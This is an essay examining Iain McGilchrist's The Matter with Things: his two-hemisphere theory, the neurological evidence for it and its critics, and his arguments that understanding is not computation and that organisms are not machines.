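# Iain McGilchrist's The Matter with Things on why understanding is not computation

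## The book and its account of the two brain hemispheres

*The Matter with Things* (2021) is a two-volume work of neuroscience and philosophy by the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist. In nearly 1,600 pages, he argues that people in the modern West have come to rely on one way of attending to the world, which takes things apart to use them, and that they no longer notice what it leaves out. He links this habit to the brain's left hemisphere. His later conclusions, that living things are not machines and that computation never amounts to understanding, depend on this claim.

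McGilchrist studied English at Oxford, held a fellowship at All Souls College, where he taught literature and philosophy, and then retrained as a doctor (Prospect, *Iain McGilchrist and the battle over the left-brain, right-brain theory*, 2022). In his essay *Can the divided brain tell us anything about the ultimate nature of reality?*, he attributes the change to his frustration that literary critics destroyed whatever he prized in a poem by spelling it out. In 1990, at the Maudsley, a psychiatric hospital in London, he heard John Cutting lecture on the right hemisphere. McGilchrist's teachers had considered it about as gifted as a chimpanzee, but Cutting's observations of patients suggested that almost everything people do depends on it.

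*The Master and His Emissary* (2009) grew out of that lecture and fifteen to twenty years of reading. The title refers to a fable about a wise ruler whose cleverest envoy seizes power and ruins the country. McGilchrist cast the right hemisphere as the ruler and the left as the envoy, and he read Western history as a long shift of power between them. In *The Matter with Things*, he updates the evidence about the brain and considers what follows from it. Part I covers the faculties that give people access to the world, such as attention, perception, judgement and intelligence. Part II discusses science, reason, intuition and imagination as paths to truth. Part III is about the nature of reality, including time, matter, consciousness, value and the sacred.

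Reviewers disagreed about the book. Prospect praised it warmly, and the journal Philosophical Investigations published a twelve-page *Critical Notice* by Rupert Read (2022). The philosopher Raymond Tallis, in *Left-Thinking People*, his 2022 review for the Literary Review, found the whole project misconceived. Robert M. Ellis, in *The Matter with ‘The Matter with Things’*, called it a "huge disappointment", although McGilchrist had written the foreword to one of Ellis's books.

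### Two kinds of attention

The hemisphere hypothesis starts with a bird eating seed off gravel. To pick out the seed, the bird needs a narrow attention fixed on something it already wants. It also needs a broad, patient attention to whatever else may appear, or a predator would soon catch it. In his *Boyle Lecture 2026*, a public lecture on science and religion, McGilchrist argues that a single mass of neurons can hardly manage both at once, and that brains have two halves for this reason. Birds tend to feed using the right eye, which connects to the left hemisphere, and to watch for predators with the left eye. Cuttlefish similarly attack prey on their right and scan for danger on their left, as he points out in *A response to commentators* (2019), his reply to a group of academic critics.

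McGilchrist argues that the kind of attention a creature pays affects what it finds, so two kinds of attention will yield two different experiences of the same world. The left hemisphere contributes what he calls apprehension (from the Latin for holding on to something), which is getting and using what one already knows. In humans, apprehension extends to the right hand and to the parts of language that specify things by naming them. The right hemisphere contributes comprehension (literally, holding together), which is seeing a whole in its context. This includes the kind of whole he calls a Gestalt, which loses something when someone breaks it into parts.

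He also contrasts re-presentation with presence. Someone who moves to a new town at first notices the sights and smells of each street. A month later, they rely on a few remembered routes. These routes are a re-presentation, a simplified stand-in that is more useful than the full experience for getting to work but misleading if mistaken for the town itself. McGilchrist holds that new experience engages the right hemisphere first and that the left takes over as the experience becomes familiar. The simplified version must then be put back into a wider context to mean anything. Philosophy Now's *Iain McGilchrists Naturalized Metaphysics* describes this step as the right hemisphere making sense of the left's representations.

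McGilchrist has spent years disowning the old story of a logical left brain and an emotional right brain, though his account can sound like it. He agrees that research in the 1980s and 1990s refuted that story, because both hemispheres take part in everything people do. But he thinks scientists then drew the wrong lesson. They had asked what each hemisphere does, when they should have asked how it does it. He illustrates the difference in *A response to commentators* with a new Ferrari and an old banger, which carry out much the same functions in different ways.

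McGilchrist does not always keep "what" a hemisphere does separate from "how" it does it, though. He assigns melody, humour and most of emotional life mainly to the right hemisphere, and those are things people do rather than ways of doing them. Some overlap is unavoidable in testing the hypothesis, since the simplest way to learn how a hemisphere works is to see what goes wrong when it stops working.

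### The evidence from delusions

McGilchrist reports that he examined about twenty-five delusional syndromes for the book, and that all but one occur always, or much more often, after damage to the right hemisphere. In Capgras syndrome, a patient believes that an impostor has replaced someone close, such as a husband or daughter. In Fregoli syndrome, the patient takes strangers for familiar people in disguise. Patients with somatoparaphrenia deny that a paralysed arm is their own, and some name someone else as its owner.

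A review article, *Delusions and the Right Hemisphere* (2017), offers a reason for the pattern. Capgras patients recognise a face but lack the faint bodily response, measurable on the skin, that normally accompanies a familiar one. This deficit cannot be the whole cause, because some people who have it never form the belief. Something must also have kept the patient from rejecting an absurd explanation, and several researchers place the ability to reject such explanations in the right frontal lobe. The review describes an experiment in which patients heard a story with nonsensical elements and then retold it. Those with left-hemisphere damage looked puzzled and left out the nonsense, as healthy listeners did, while those with right-hemisphere damage kept it and supplied reasons for it.

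Case counts support the same conclusion. According to *Delusions and the Right Hemisphere*, Darby and Prasad gathered 61 published cases of delusional misidentification with a known lesion and found right-hemisphere damage in 92 per cent of them. Published cases are a poor sample because doctors write up the ones that strike them. Kakegawa, Isono and colleagues (2020), in *Incidence and lesions causative of delusional misidentification syndrome after stroke*, avoided that problem by following 874 consecutive first-stroke patients in the rehabilitation wards of two Japanese hospitals. Ten had Fregoli syndrome, all with right-hemisphere lesions, although left-hemisphere lesions were more common in the sample, at 387 against 294. If side made no difference among patients with damage to one hemisphere, the chance of all ten having right-hemisphere lesions would be about one in five thousand.

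That is good evidence that the side matters, but it is less clear that it matters because of a whole hemisphere's style of attention. All ten patients also neglected the left half of space, which fits McGilchrist's emphasis on attention, but so did 115 patients who had no such delusion. When Kakegawa and colleagues compared the ten with 24 of those 115, the damage peculiar to the deluded patients clustered around a single tract joining the frontal and temporal lobes. This looks at least as much like a fault in one circuit that happens to lie on the right as like a change in the whole hemisphere's attention. Staff also detected the delusions largely from what patients said, and strokes in the left hemisphere often take away speech, so delusions in those patients may have been missed.

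Psychiatric records show yet another pattern. Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*, searched the files of a North London mental health service and found 34 people with Capgras delusion, two thirds of whom had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or a related disorder six months later. The scans showed no bias towards the right hemisphere, nor did those in an earlier series of 84 cases. Only seven of the 34 had a usable scan, far too few to overturn the stroke evidence. But as the series illustrates, people often develop these delusions with no known lesion, so McGilchrist's "all but one", which describes what follows brain damage, does not automatically apply to delusion in general.

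McGilchrist's claim about intelligence has much less support. He says that IQ depends more on the right hemisphere than on the left, and that when a brain injury lowers someone's IQ, the injury is far more often on the right. He gives no study or figure for this in the lecture. A fair comparison would have to match the injuries by size and account for patients who cannot speak well enough to take the test, most of whom have left-hemisphere damage. Excluding those patients would make the left hemisphere look less important to IQ than it is.

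### What neuroscientists dispute

The sharpest scientific critic is the neuroscientist Michael Spezio, who wrote one of the 2019 commentaries and returned to the subject after the Boyle lecture. In *The Boyle Lectures and the Brain* (2026), he says the hypothesis borders on pseudoscience, partly because McGilchrist never specifies measurements that could count against it. Much of the argument between Spezio and McGilchrist has been about metaphor. If the right hemisphere is the one that handles context and implicit meaning, it should matter most when people understand a figure of speech.

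In 2019 McGilchrist defended that prediction by separating fresh metaphors from stale ones. He argued in *A response to commentators* that the left hemisphere can handle a cliché such as "babies are angels", while "rainclouds are pregnant ghosts" takes imagination. One study used both kinds of phrase and showed words to one side of people's vision at a time, so that the opposite hemisphere received them first. The results showed the division he expected. Where brain scans found nothing on the right, he replied that scanning often misses differences between the hemispheres, because a task done on one side can set off activity in the matching region on the other. He trusted lesion studies more.

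Spezio's newer evidence challenges the strongest part of that defence. He cites a 2018 study by Cardillo, McQuire and Chatterjee in which every patient with a selective impairment for metaphor had damage on the left, and none had it on the right. He also cites a 2023 analysis that pooled thirty imaging studies with 480 participants and found five regions active in metaphor comprehension, all in the left hemisphere. McGilchrist's doubts about scanning may weaken the pooled analysis, but they don't apply to the 2018 study, which used the method he prefers. But Spezio goes too far when he portrays McGilchrist as simply dismissing imaging. In 2019 McGilchrist cited a good deal of it and quoted with approval the conclusion that researchers should combine methods.

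McGilchrist's claims about attention are better supported. When people see a large letter made up of small ones, the left hemisphere responds more to the small letters and the right to the large shape. *A response to commentators* cites dozens of studies for this difference, along with two reviews from 2016 and 2017, whereas Spezio's counter-example was a single study of hearing in 24 women. Onur Güntürkün, a prizewinning researcher on asymmetry in nervous systems, told the newspaper Die Zeit in 2013 that he thought McGilchrist was right at a deep level.

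The difference in attention is real, the link between right-sided damage and certain delusions is strong, and the argument from metaphor has weakened. The inference from such findings to two complete and coherent worldviews is McGilchrist's own. In a reply to Spezio, Fraser Watts suggests that anyone who doubts the neuroscience can still take the theory as psychology, a description of two modes of thought that need not be located in separate halves of the brain. This is a sensible way to read much of the book, but without the hemispheres McGilchrist can no longer use brain-damaged patients to show which mode deserves more trust.

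### Half-brains as persons

Some critics object to how McGilchrist describes the hemispheres before they turn to the data. He calls the left hemisphere overconfident, unaware of its own ignorance and fond of consistency. Tallis complains that he treats halves of brains as if they were people. The philosopher de Haan had made a similar objection in 2019, calling it a fallacy to attribute to a part what only the whole person can do.

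McGilchrist replied to de Haan that "the left hemisphere thinks" is shorthand for a person relying on the left hemisphere. He added that the shorthand is less misleading than talk of circuits and modules, because each hemisphere can sustain consciousness by itself. Researchers who worked for years with split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the hemispheres, came to speak of the two sides as separate people. He also argued that a part can share the qualities of its whole, just as ten bars of Elgar's "Nimrod" have much of the character of the piece. These arguments reasonably defend his way of speaking, but they do not show that an intact brain contains two points of view.

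Tallis also asks how McGilchrist escaped the left hemisphere's influence if it dominates everyone's thinking, and whether he has "a third hemisphere" from which to judge the other two. McGilchrist could reply that, on his account, both hemispheres are at work in every healthy person and combine their contributions below the level of awareness. But then the left hemisphere's dominance is a bad habit of thought that people can notice and correct through ordinary argument and shared culture, which is more or less what Tallis believes.

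Tallis ends by calling the book "a rather reductionist critique of reductionism". The charge is wrong in one sense, because McGilchrist does not think that brains produce minds. He holds that consciousness comes before matter, and Beshara Magazine quotes him as writing "You are not your brain; you are a living human being". Tallis knows about these disclaimers. He objects that the discussion keeps coming back to which hemisphere is responsible, whatever the subject, from creativity to the cosmos, and this is hard to deny.

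### From a reliable hemisphere to a true philosophy

It keeps coming back there because McGilchrist thinks the hemispheres can help to settle philosophical disputes. In the Boyle lecture the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The hemispheres support two pictures of the world that are logically incompatible, and a philosopher who wants to be consistent will tend to rely on one of them.
2. The right hemisphere attends, perceives and judges more reliably than the left.
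3. Each picture leaves recognisable marks on a style of thinking.
4. A philosophy that bears the marks of the right hemisphere is therefore, other things being equal, more likely to be true.

McGilchrist uses this reasoning to favour a view of the world as wholes and relations over one of separate parts. The same reasoning supports the likeness he sees between AI and the left hemisphere.

The evidence for the hemispheres' reliability comes from questions with checkable answers. One of Kakegawa's stroke patients took a nurse for his wife, and anyone on the ward could see that he was wrong. Nobody can check so directly whether time flows or whether the cosmos has a purpose, and a faculty that is good at recognizing people may not be reliable on either question. Materialist philosophers also normally have two working hemispheres. McGilchrist assigns materialism to the left one because it resembles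 that hemisphere's way of thinking, and a critic can accept every lesion study but still reject the resemblance.

An exchange about ethics illustrates the step. Arnold, another of the 2019 commentators, asked whether we should prefer an ethics of duty to utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, just because the right hemisphere favours it. McGilchrist thought the question was fair and called his answer partial. He noted in *A response to commentators* that when researchers suppressed a region of the right hemisphere, people judged an accidental poisoning to be worse than a failed attempt at murder. He added that utilitarian judgements are more common in people with frontal damage or low empathy. A utilitarian can accept all of this, because the findings concern how people arrive at a judgement, and someone can arrive at a correct judgement for bad reasons.

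Ellis accepts the science of the hemispheres, and says that every reference he followed up proved sound, but he objects to McGilchrist's metaphysics. On McGilchrist's own account, the left hemisphere deals in explicit, general representations detached from any context, and a theory of how everything ultimately is would seem to be exactly that. A right-hemisphere metaphysics is then a contradiction in terms. McGilchrist claims in the book to know only the small part of reality visible from where he stands, but Ellis thinks he abandons this modesty almost at once in Part III. Ellis's objection proves too much if it rules out every general statement, including his own. But it does identify a real tension, because McGilchrist distrusts explicit systems and yet spends hundreds of pages setting one out.

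McGilchrist himself claims only a "greater chance" of getting closer to the truth, other things being equal. With the claim limited in this way, the hemisphere evidence might be a reason to prefer one of two philosophies that are otherwise equally well supported. It cannot replace arguments about time, life or understanding, which have to be judged on their merits.

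## Why McGilchrist holds that understanding is more than computation

McGilchrist's argument about understanding draws on the hemispheres, but parts of it could stand without them. He develops it across several chapters of *The Matter with Things*, mainly those on cognitive intelligence, reason and intuition, and never sets it out as a single proof. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is at bottom understanding, and to understand something is to see it whole and in context, including what nobody has stated.
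2. Computation carries out explicit procedures on symbols that stand in for things.
3. Making something explicit, or taking it out of context, changes it, so the procedures no longer deal with what the person understood.
4. A procedure can keep conclusions consistent with their starting points, but it cannot supply those starting points or detect that they are wrong.
5. In people, skill at procedures and a grasp of meaning come apart. The left hemisphere is better at procedures and the right at meaning.
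6. Understanding is therefore not computation, and no increase in computing speed or power will turn one into the other.

For the first premise, McGilchrist borrows a definition of intelligence published in the Wall Street Journal in 1994. According to a chapter summary on the blog Philosophics, the definition covers reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience, and a broader capacity for "catching on" and "making sense" of things. McGilchrist regards computers as tools that extend intelligence but are not a source of it. The definition does not support this view, because it lists things a mind can do without specifying how, so anything that did them all would qualify. His case for excluding computers therefore depends on what he adds to the definition about wholes and context.

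He also ranks information below knowledge, and knowledge below understanding. In *Science and Metaphysics*, McGilchrist (2023) calls information only a constituent of knowledge, and says that people may learn from new facts how to use a thing without learning what it is. A medical student, for example, can know the right dose of a drug without knowing why it works. On McGilchrist's account, people understand a thing when they see that it resembles something they already understand, and the student has not seen such a resemblance. But the first things anyone understands cannot be understood this way, because there is nothing earlier to compare them to. McGilchrist answers that knowledge ultimately comes from experience, "for which there are no propositions" (quoted in Gault's review, *The Matter with Things by Iain McGilchrist*).

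### Reason and rationality

McGilchrist thinks that English uses "reason" for two importantly different things. In passages quoted in The Daily Eudemon's *The Difference between "Reason" and "Rationality"*, he calls one of them rationality, which proceeds step by step and corresponds to the German *Verstand* and the Latin *ratio*. The other is reason proper (*Vernunft*, *intellectus*), a rounded understanding that balances rationality with intuition, emotion and imagination. Rationality by itself is "a consistency tool, and nothing more".

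A person can reason consistently and still be mad. Ellis singles out as illuminating McGilchrist's discussion of the "reason of the madman", which describes how some mentally ill people argue rigorously from narrowed premises. A man who believes that an impostor has replaced his wife can explain away her passport, her memories and her tears without contradicting himself. More logic will not help him, because his mistake is in his starting premise.

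McGilchrist does not reject reason, and he was annoyed when the writer Kenan Malik took him for an enemy of it. In the exchange that Malik (2013) published as *Split Brain, Split Views*, McGilchrist says he criticises only "a mindless rationality which neglects judgment and experience". He compares his distinction to Aristotle's between practical wisdom and technical skill. In *How we got into this mess, and the way out*, the philosopher Charles Foster gives mathematics as an example of intuition and reasoning working together. Mathematicians often reach a conclusion by intuition first, and may then spend a career looking for the proof. The search is worthwhile partly because some conclusions that felt certain turn out to be false.

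The fourth premise goes back to *The Master and His Emissary*, where McGilchrist argues that rationality depends on foundations it did not produce. He says it can only provide consistency "once the system is up and running", a phrase quoted in The Daily Eudemon. Philosophers have a related argument about a regress of rules. To apply a rule, a person must judge that a case falls under it. If that judgement needs a further rule, applying the further rule needs another, and the person never gets started. At some point they must see what to do without relying on another rule.

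The usual reply is that the regress only rules out the view that every step in thinking means consulting an instruction. A thermostat set to 18 degrees turns on the heating without consulting a rule about what counts as 18 degrees. The way it is built ends the regress. Neurons or circuits could do the same for a much more complicated process. McGilchrist can fairly say that a thermostat doesn't see anything, but the regress does not show that no mechanism could see.

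Gödel's theorem has a smaller role in McGilchrist's case. In *Can the divided brain tell us anything about the ultimate nature of reality?*, he names Gödel among thinkers who began with step-by-step analysis and reached results that support the right hemisphere's outlook. Gödel proved that if a machine could list a consistent set of axioms for basic arithmetic, some true statement about numbers cannot be proved from them. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose went much further, arguing that people can see that the unprovable statement is true, so human minds are not machines.

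Most logicians reject that step. A person can see that the statement is true only by assuming that the axioms are consistent, and a machine can also prove that the statement is true if the axioms are consistent. A mathematician could outdo a machine that reproduced her reasoning only if she knew that this reasoning was consistent, and nobody has such a guarantee. The theorem limits what one fixed set of axioms can prove, but it doesn't show that human understanding goes beyond those limits.

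### Intuition and its critics

If reason depends on intuition, McGilchrist has to defend intuition against the charge that it mostly misleads. His main opponent is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose *Thinking, Fast and Slow* contrasts quick, automatic judgement with slow analysis and traces many errors to the quick kind. According to VoegelinView's *Social Psychologists’ Attack on Intuition and Expertise*, McGilchrist checked the studies that Kahneman cites against experts and found that Kahneman had misdescribed them. One study that Kahneman described as being about chest X-rays was about gastroenterology, and three of its nine radiologists were not fully qualified. Kahneman also cited a review of 46 studies to show how unreliable experts are, but only nine of those studies were critical.

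These corrections are damaging, but McGilchrist is less convincing about a study of auditors, whose judgements had a stability of 0.79. He considers this high, and objects that Kahneman turned it into a contradiction rate of 20 per cent. If the figure is the share of repeated judgements that matched, the two men are reporting the same result. McGilchrist also argues that Kahneman's warning that unreliable judgements cannot be valid predictors does not apply to experts, because they diagnose rather than predict. But inconsistency is a problem in diagnosis too, because a doctor who reads the same scan in two incompatible ways has got it wrong at least once.

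McGilchrist's best example is a man who assessed racehorses for a betting syndicate. He looked at the horses for about two minutes before races that were often won by a tenth of a second, and he consistently beat the odds. He could not explain how, and this troubled him so much that he would ring back and tell the syndicate to bet less. These second calls cost so much money that the syndicate told him to stop making them. The Strategy Unit, a health service research group, pairs this story with one about motorcycle racers on the Isle of Man, some of whom recorded winning times after they had given up and eased off.

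Ellis thinks the discussion of Kahneman is almost the only successful application of hemisphere science in the book, but he complains that McGilchrist defends intuition almost entirely through experts such as physicians, and ignores people who claim to know by intuition how the universe works or what a stranger on the internet is like. The difference matters because the horse assessor learned within minutes of each race whether he was right, while someone with an intuition about the cosmos never finds out. People also can't tell good intuitions from bad by how sure they feel. The assessor was right despite being unsure, and VoegelinView cites a 2018 study by Leach and Weick which found that confidence in one's intuition does not indicate its quality. Intuitions therefore need an outside check, which usually comes from the slow analysis McGilchrist wants to keep subordinate.

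A further difficulty is that intuition might be reliable and still be a kind of computation. In *We Know More Than We Can Tell*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2023) defends intuition as warmly as McGilchrist does, but explains it as the unconscious use of simple rules that suit their surroundings. A fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, and he may not know he is doing it. *Intuition in Kahneman and Tversky's psychology of rationality* (2014) points out that Kahneman and many of his fiercest critics share this general view. They disagree about how well the rules of thumb work, but assume that there are rules. McGilchrist could reply that a rule can describe what someone does without being what they follow, just as planets fit Newton's equations without solving them. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain what the fielder is doing instead.

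### What happens when something becomes explicit

McGilchrist's third premise generalises his old complaint about literary critics. In an interview with Gault and Clark (2023), also titled *The Matter with Things*, he compared paraphrasing a poem to explaining a joke. The book also cites the philosopher Bryan Magee's observation that no words can describe the shading and folds of a towel dropped on a bathroom floor. The horse assessor might be another example, since trying to examine his judgement made it worse.

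Yet these examples have less in common than they seem to. An explained joke stops being funny, but the listener may well understand it better than before. Skilled performers often need a period of explicit analysis. McGilchrist himself says that a pianist takes a sonata apart in practice, but must no longer be aware of the parts in performance. Magee's towel can't be captured in words, but a digital photograph stores its shading as a long list of numbers, in far more detail than any sentence could. McGilchrist would answer that a photograph is still a re-presentation, and that nobody encounters the towel itself in a list of numbers. This may be true, but then the photograph lacks the experience of the towel rather than information about it. The third premise becomes a claim about consciousness, and it needs a separate argument that understanding requires consciousness.

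### The porcupine and the monkey

The most vivid evidence for the fifth premise comes from an experiment by Deglin and Kinsbourne (1996) on psychiatric patients receiving electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the head to cause a seizure. When doctors treat only one side, that hemisphere works poorly for a while. The researchers gave the same patients syllogisms to solve while they were recovering from treatment on the left, and again while they were recovering from treatment on the right. The syllogisms' premises could be true or false, and their subjects familiar or unfamiliar.

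The premises of one syllogism were that all monkeys climb trees and that the porcupine is a monkey, and the experimenter asked whether the porcupine climbs trees. With her right hemisphere suppressed, a patient answered that it does, since it is a monkey. When asked whether a porcupine really is a monkey, she said she knew it wasn't. But when the experimenter repeated the syllogism, she gave the same answer, because that was what was written on the card. With her left hemisphere suppressed, she protested that the porcupine is not a monkey and would not accept the conclusion.

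The wider results followed this pattern. While the right hemisphere was out of action, patients usually reasoned from the premises they were given, even when they knew these were false and the conclusion was absurd. While the left was out of action, the same patients relied on what they already knew and refused to answer when the content was false or unfamiliar.

McGilchrist takes this as a clear case of the left hemisphere preferring consistency to truth. The patient could say that a porcupine is not a monkey but failed to use that information, which illustrates the gap he describes between information and understanding.

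A logician would judge the answers differently. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whether or not the premises are in fact true. The patient who said that the porcupine climbs trees had drawn the conclusion that followed from the premises. VoegelinView describes a similar puzzle: there are no camels in Germany, and Dresden is in Germany, so are there camels in Dresden? People from cultures without writing tend to reply that they have never been to Germany. A student used to such exercises sees that the answer depends only on the premises. Mathematicians often prove a theorem by supposing that it is false and deriving a contradiction, which they could not do if they refused to reason from premises they disbelieve.

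In each condition, the patients lacked something that understanding requires. A person who understands the syllogism can say both that the conclusion follows and that it is false, and can work out from the situation which answer the questioner wants. The patients lost track of the facts when the right hemisphere was suppressed, and lost the ability to suppose when the left was. The experiment supports McGilchrist's view that people need both hemispheres, but gives little support to the idea that understanding depends mainly on the right. It also fits poorly with his earlier statement that deductive reasoning seems to depend on the right hemisphere, because these patients deduced well with that hemisphere suppressed.

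### Exact answers and rough ones

Arithmetic is a second example. McGilchrist told Gault and Clark that calculating is not the same as mathematics, and that the left hemisphere is better at calculating because it is better at carrying out procedures. But in the Boyle lecture, he added that it is worse at estimating answers. He concluded that the left hemisphere does not understand what it is doing or what its answers mean.

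The inference has some appeal. Suppose someone multiplies 48 by 21, misplaces the decimal point and writes 10,080. Anyone with a feel for numbers notices that the answer should be near 1,000, but someone who can only follow the steps has no reason to suspect a mistake. This is why teachers use estimation to test understanding.

But estimating can be a procedure too. Rounding 48 to 50 and 21 to 20 and then multiplying is a rule that a child can memorize. The difference between the hemispheres, if it holds up (the lecture cites no experiment), might only mean that one uses an exact method and the other an approximate one. More generally, when brain damage or suppressing a hemisphere impairs one ability but spares another, this shows that the two depend on partly different tissue. Speech and face recognition can be separated in this way, and nobody concludes that only one of them is computation.

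### Two senses of computation

Whether McGilchrist's argument succeeds depends heavily on what "computation" means in the second premise. In the narrow sense, it means following written rules for handling symbols, as a clerk does in long division. The wide sense covers any process a computer could in principle carry out, including one that it learned from examples and that no one ever wrote down as rules.

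McGilchrist nearly always has the narrow sense of computation in mind. The Boyle lecture refers to "known procedures", and in First Things' *Resist the Machine Apocalypse* he describes the left hemisphere as manipulating "tokens or symbols for aspects of experience". His argument against computation in this sense is strong. It helps explain why programmers struggled with expert systems, which were programs built from rules that specialists supplied. If the horse assessor cannot say how he picks a winner, nobody can write his method into a program. According to VoegelinView, such systems work only where the data are so clear that expertise is hardly needed.

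Most of this argument does not apply to computation in the wide sense. McGilchrist mentions that pigeons can tell a Picasso from a Monet, as proof that thinking does not require language. The pigeons learned from examples, and a computer can also learn to sort pictures this way without anyone stating the difference. This greatly weakens the third premise, because the expert never has to spell out the skill. It also weakens the fourth, because a process that learns can revise what it started from when new examples contradict it.

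McGilchrist could answer that everything in a computer is explicit, since programmers still wrote the learning procedure and whatever the computer learned exists as numbers that someone could print out. But his examples rely on a different sense of "explicit". He thinks explaining a poem is harmful because it replaces the poem with general statements that a reader can follow. No one could follow millions of printed numbers, or a complete wiring diagram of the assessor's brain. If writing something down in this form rules out understanding, he needs a different reason from the one he gives for poems and jokes.

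McGilchrist also has a more general reply, which would cover computation in the wide sense. In the Boyle lecture he says that a simulation can come as close to reality as you like without getting any nearer to being the real thing, just as an inch stretched to trillions of miles is no closer to infinity. But this comparison assumes what he needs to prove. A simulated calculation gives the right answer and is itself a calculation, even though a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. The comparison doesn't show whether understanding is more like the calculation or the storm.

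### Both hemispheres consist of neurons

An obvious objection to the evidence from the hemispheres is that both halves of the brain consist of the same kind of cells, which signal to one another in much the same way. If the left hemisphere computes and the right understands, their material cannot explain the difference. Either both compute, and so computation can produce understanding, or neither does, and the left hemisphere's failings are no evidence about computers. The objection to treating half-brains as persons, which Malik also makes, adds to the difficulty, because if only a whole person understands anything, then neither hemisphere does.

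McGilchrist can accept that neither hemisphere is a machine. In his exchange with Malik, he says that a neuron is a partly autonomous, self-regulating system with tens of thousands of channels, and that modelling it as a wire or a chip leaves much out. He adds, "Still less is the whole brain fully modelled as a machine." On this view, the left hemisphere is living tissue that has specialised in procedures and only resembles a computer. Its weaknesses suggest what something with only procedures would lack.

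The analogy is reasonable, but it creates a problem for his argument. He says in *Can the divided brain tell us anything about the ultimate nature of reality?* that the nervous system works more like the right hemisphere than the left. If so, flexible, living tissue can give rise to rigid, rule-bound thinking, and the character of the parts does not determine the character of what they do together. A defender of computation can reply that what a computer's circuits do together need not be rigid either, even though each circuit follows rigid rules. To answer this, McGilchrist has to show that living things do something that no arrangement of mechanical parts could do, and a comparison between two living hemispheres cannot show that.

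## Why he rejects the machine as a model of brains and living things

McGilchrist argues in Chapter 12 of the book, "The science of life", that living things do what no arrangement of mechanical parts could do. He later posted the chapter online in instalments. In the second, *Ch 12 extract 2*, he acknowledges a large debt to the philosophers of science Daniel Nicholson and John Dupré. Their collection *Everything Flows* (2018) treats organisms as processes, which exist only by continuing to happen, and many of McGilchrist's contrasts between organisms and machines come from their work. In a later instalment of *Ch 12*, he adds his own claim that the machine model is popular because the left hemisphere prefers lifeless parts that it can control. This explanation matters only if the model is wrong on other grounds, so his argument depends on the biology.

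### How biologists talk

According to McGilchrist, most biologists endorse the machine model when asked, and they constantly write about genetic mechanisms, immune mechanisms and clock mechanisms. But when they describe what they see, they use words that he thinks don't fit any machine, including his car. These words point to five features of organisms: co-ordination ("regulate", "adapt"), wholeness ("integrate"), value ("errors", "heal"), meaning ("recognise" and "interpret" signals) and purpose (molecules have "targets" and "recruit" one another). Together these suggest a sixth feature, which he calls self-realisation.

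He anticipates the reply that this language is only a manner of speaking, as when a driver says the engine is struggling, and answers that biologists cannot do without it. But a car is an easy comparison. Engineers say that a thermostat regulates, a disk drive corrects errors and a missile has a target, and they would also find it hard to work without such words. The word "mechanism" is also looser than he allows. Stephen Talbott, a writer on biology who is the source of much of McGilchrist's argument here, writes in The New Atlantis that phrases like "causal mechanism" often convey little more than lawful physical causation. A biologist who uses the word that way does not contradict herself when she says that a cell repairs its DNA.

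### Eight differences

McGilchrist then lists eight ways in which organisms differ from machines:

1. An organism has no off switch. A machine can stand idle and start again, but an organism that stops is dead.
2. A machine stays at rest until something moves it, so what needs explaining is how it changes. An organism changes all the time, so what needs explaining is how it stays the same.
3. Causes in a machine run in a line from part to part. In an organism they form networks, with loops and with many causes for each effect.
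4. Action in an organism goes both ways. An enzyme and the molecule it works on adjust to each other, and organisms alter the surroundings that shape them.
5. The parts change with their context. A gasket is the same wherever someone puts it, but the same DNA gives rise to a nerve cell in one place and a blood cell in another.
6. The whole shapes the parts. A liver or a heart does not exist before the body and then go into it, but takes form as the body grows.
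7. Organisms have blurred edges. People depend on the bacteria in their gut, and a termite makes little sense apart from its colony.
8. Organisms make themselves. Someone has to finish a computer before anyone can load its software, whereas an embryo produces the information that guides its growth while it is growing.

McGilchrist illustrates some features of living things with things that aren't alive, and even with a machine. He likens organisms to waterfalls, tornadoes and Jupiter's Red Spot, which also persist by flowing and have no sharp edge. His "classic case" of a system that gains agility from instability is the Eurofighter Typhoon, which computers keep steady in the air through constant small corrections.

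### No off switch

Dupré and Nicholson illustrate the first difference with a typewriter and a hamster. A typewriter left in an empty loft for ten years can still be used, but a hamster left there will soon die. The typewriter is close to equilibrium, the state in which nothing changes unless energy comes in from outside. The hamster stays alive only by continually taking in energy and matter to keep itself away from equilibrium.

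A machine has to exist before anyone can start it, but McGilchrist concludes that in living things activity comes before structure, or at least never after it. In a human embryo, for example, blood flows through the heart in two separate currents before any wall divides the chambers, and the wall forms in the still zone between them.

He also says that the organism would die at once if the flow stopped "even for an instant", which is too strong. Fertility clinics store human embryos in liquid nitrogen at about minus 196 degrees Celsius, where the chemistry of life effectively stops, and some have become healthy children many years later. Tardigrades, microscopic animals, can dry out almost completely and revive. In such cases the structure outlasts the flow and is enough to restart it. McGilchrist could answer that only a living process could have built the structure, but that point belongs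 to the eighth difference, not the first.

### Networks of causes

In a signalling cascade, each molecule in a series acts on the next, so that a message arriving at a cell's surface has an effect inside. Biologists used to draw these cascades as separate lines. McGilchrist cites a team of molecular biologists in Brussels who write that "everything does everything to everything". They counted 760 possible interactions among just four cascades of five steps each.

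The figure of 760 is less impressive than it sounds, because it is a calculation of possible interactions. Each of the twenty steps could promote or inhibit any of the other nineteen, which gives 20 × 19 × 2 = 760. These are interactions that might happen in cells generally, and the Brussels team themselves found it hard to reconcile so many with the specific effects that signals have in each cell. The example does discredit the idea that a cell works as a simple chain, with each step triggering the next. It doesn't show that a network cannot be mechanical, since an electricity grid is mechanical and a fault at one point in it also changes the load elsewhere.

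McGilchrist goes further and suggests that causation itself may be an artefact of cutting a continuous flow into slices. If so, this counts equally against his own claim that the whole influences the parts, because that claim is also about causes.

He bases his attack on the idea of a genetic programme on the same contrast between chains and networks. He argues that genes cannot hold enough information to specify a brain with an estimated 100 billion neurons. He puts the human total at fewer than 30,000 genes, compared with 39,000 in a water flea. He also borrows an example from Dupré. If you ask a friend to buy a loaf of bread, you will probably get one, but if you give them a fixed list of paces and turns, the first closed door will stop them. Dupré argues that living things develop so reliably that their development must work by goals.

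These are good reasons to deny that the genome is a blueprint or a list of movements. But a short program can generate a very large pattern without listing its details, and a program can also produce goal-directed behaviour, as when a satnav finds a new route after a wrong turn. The argument therefore counts against computation in the narrow sense but not in the wide sense.

### How the whole shapes the parts

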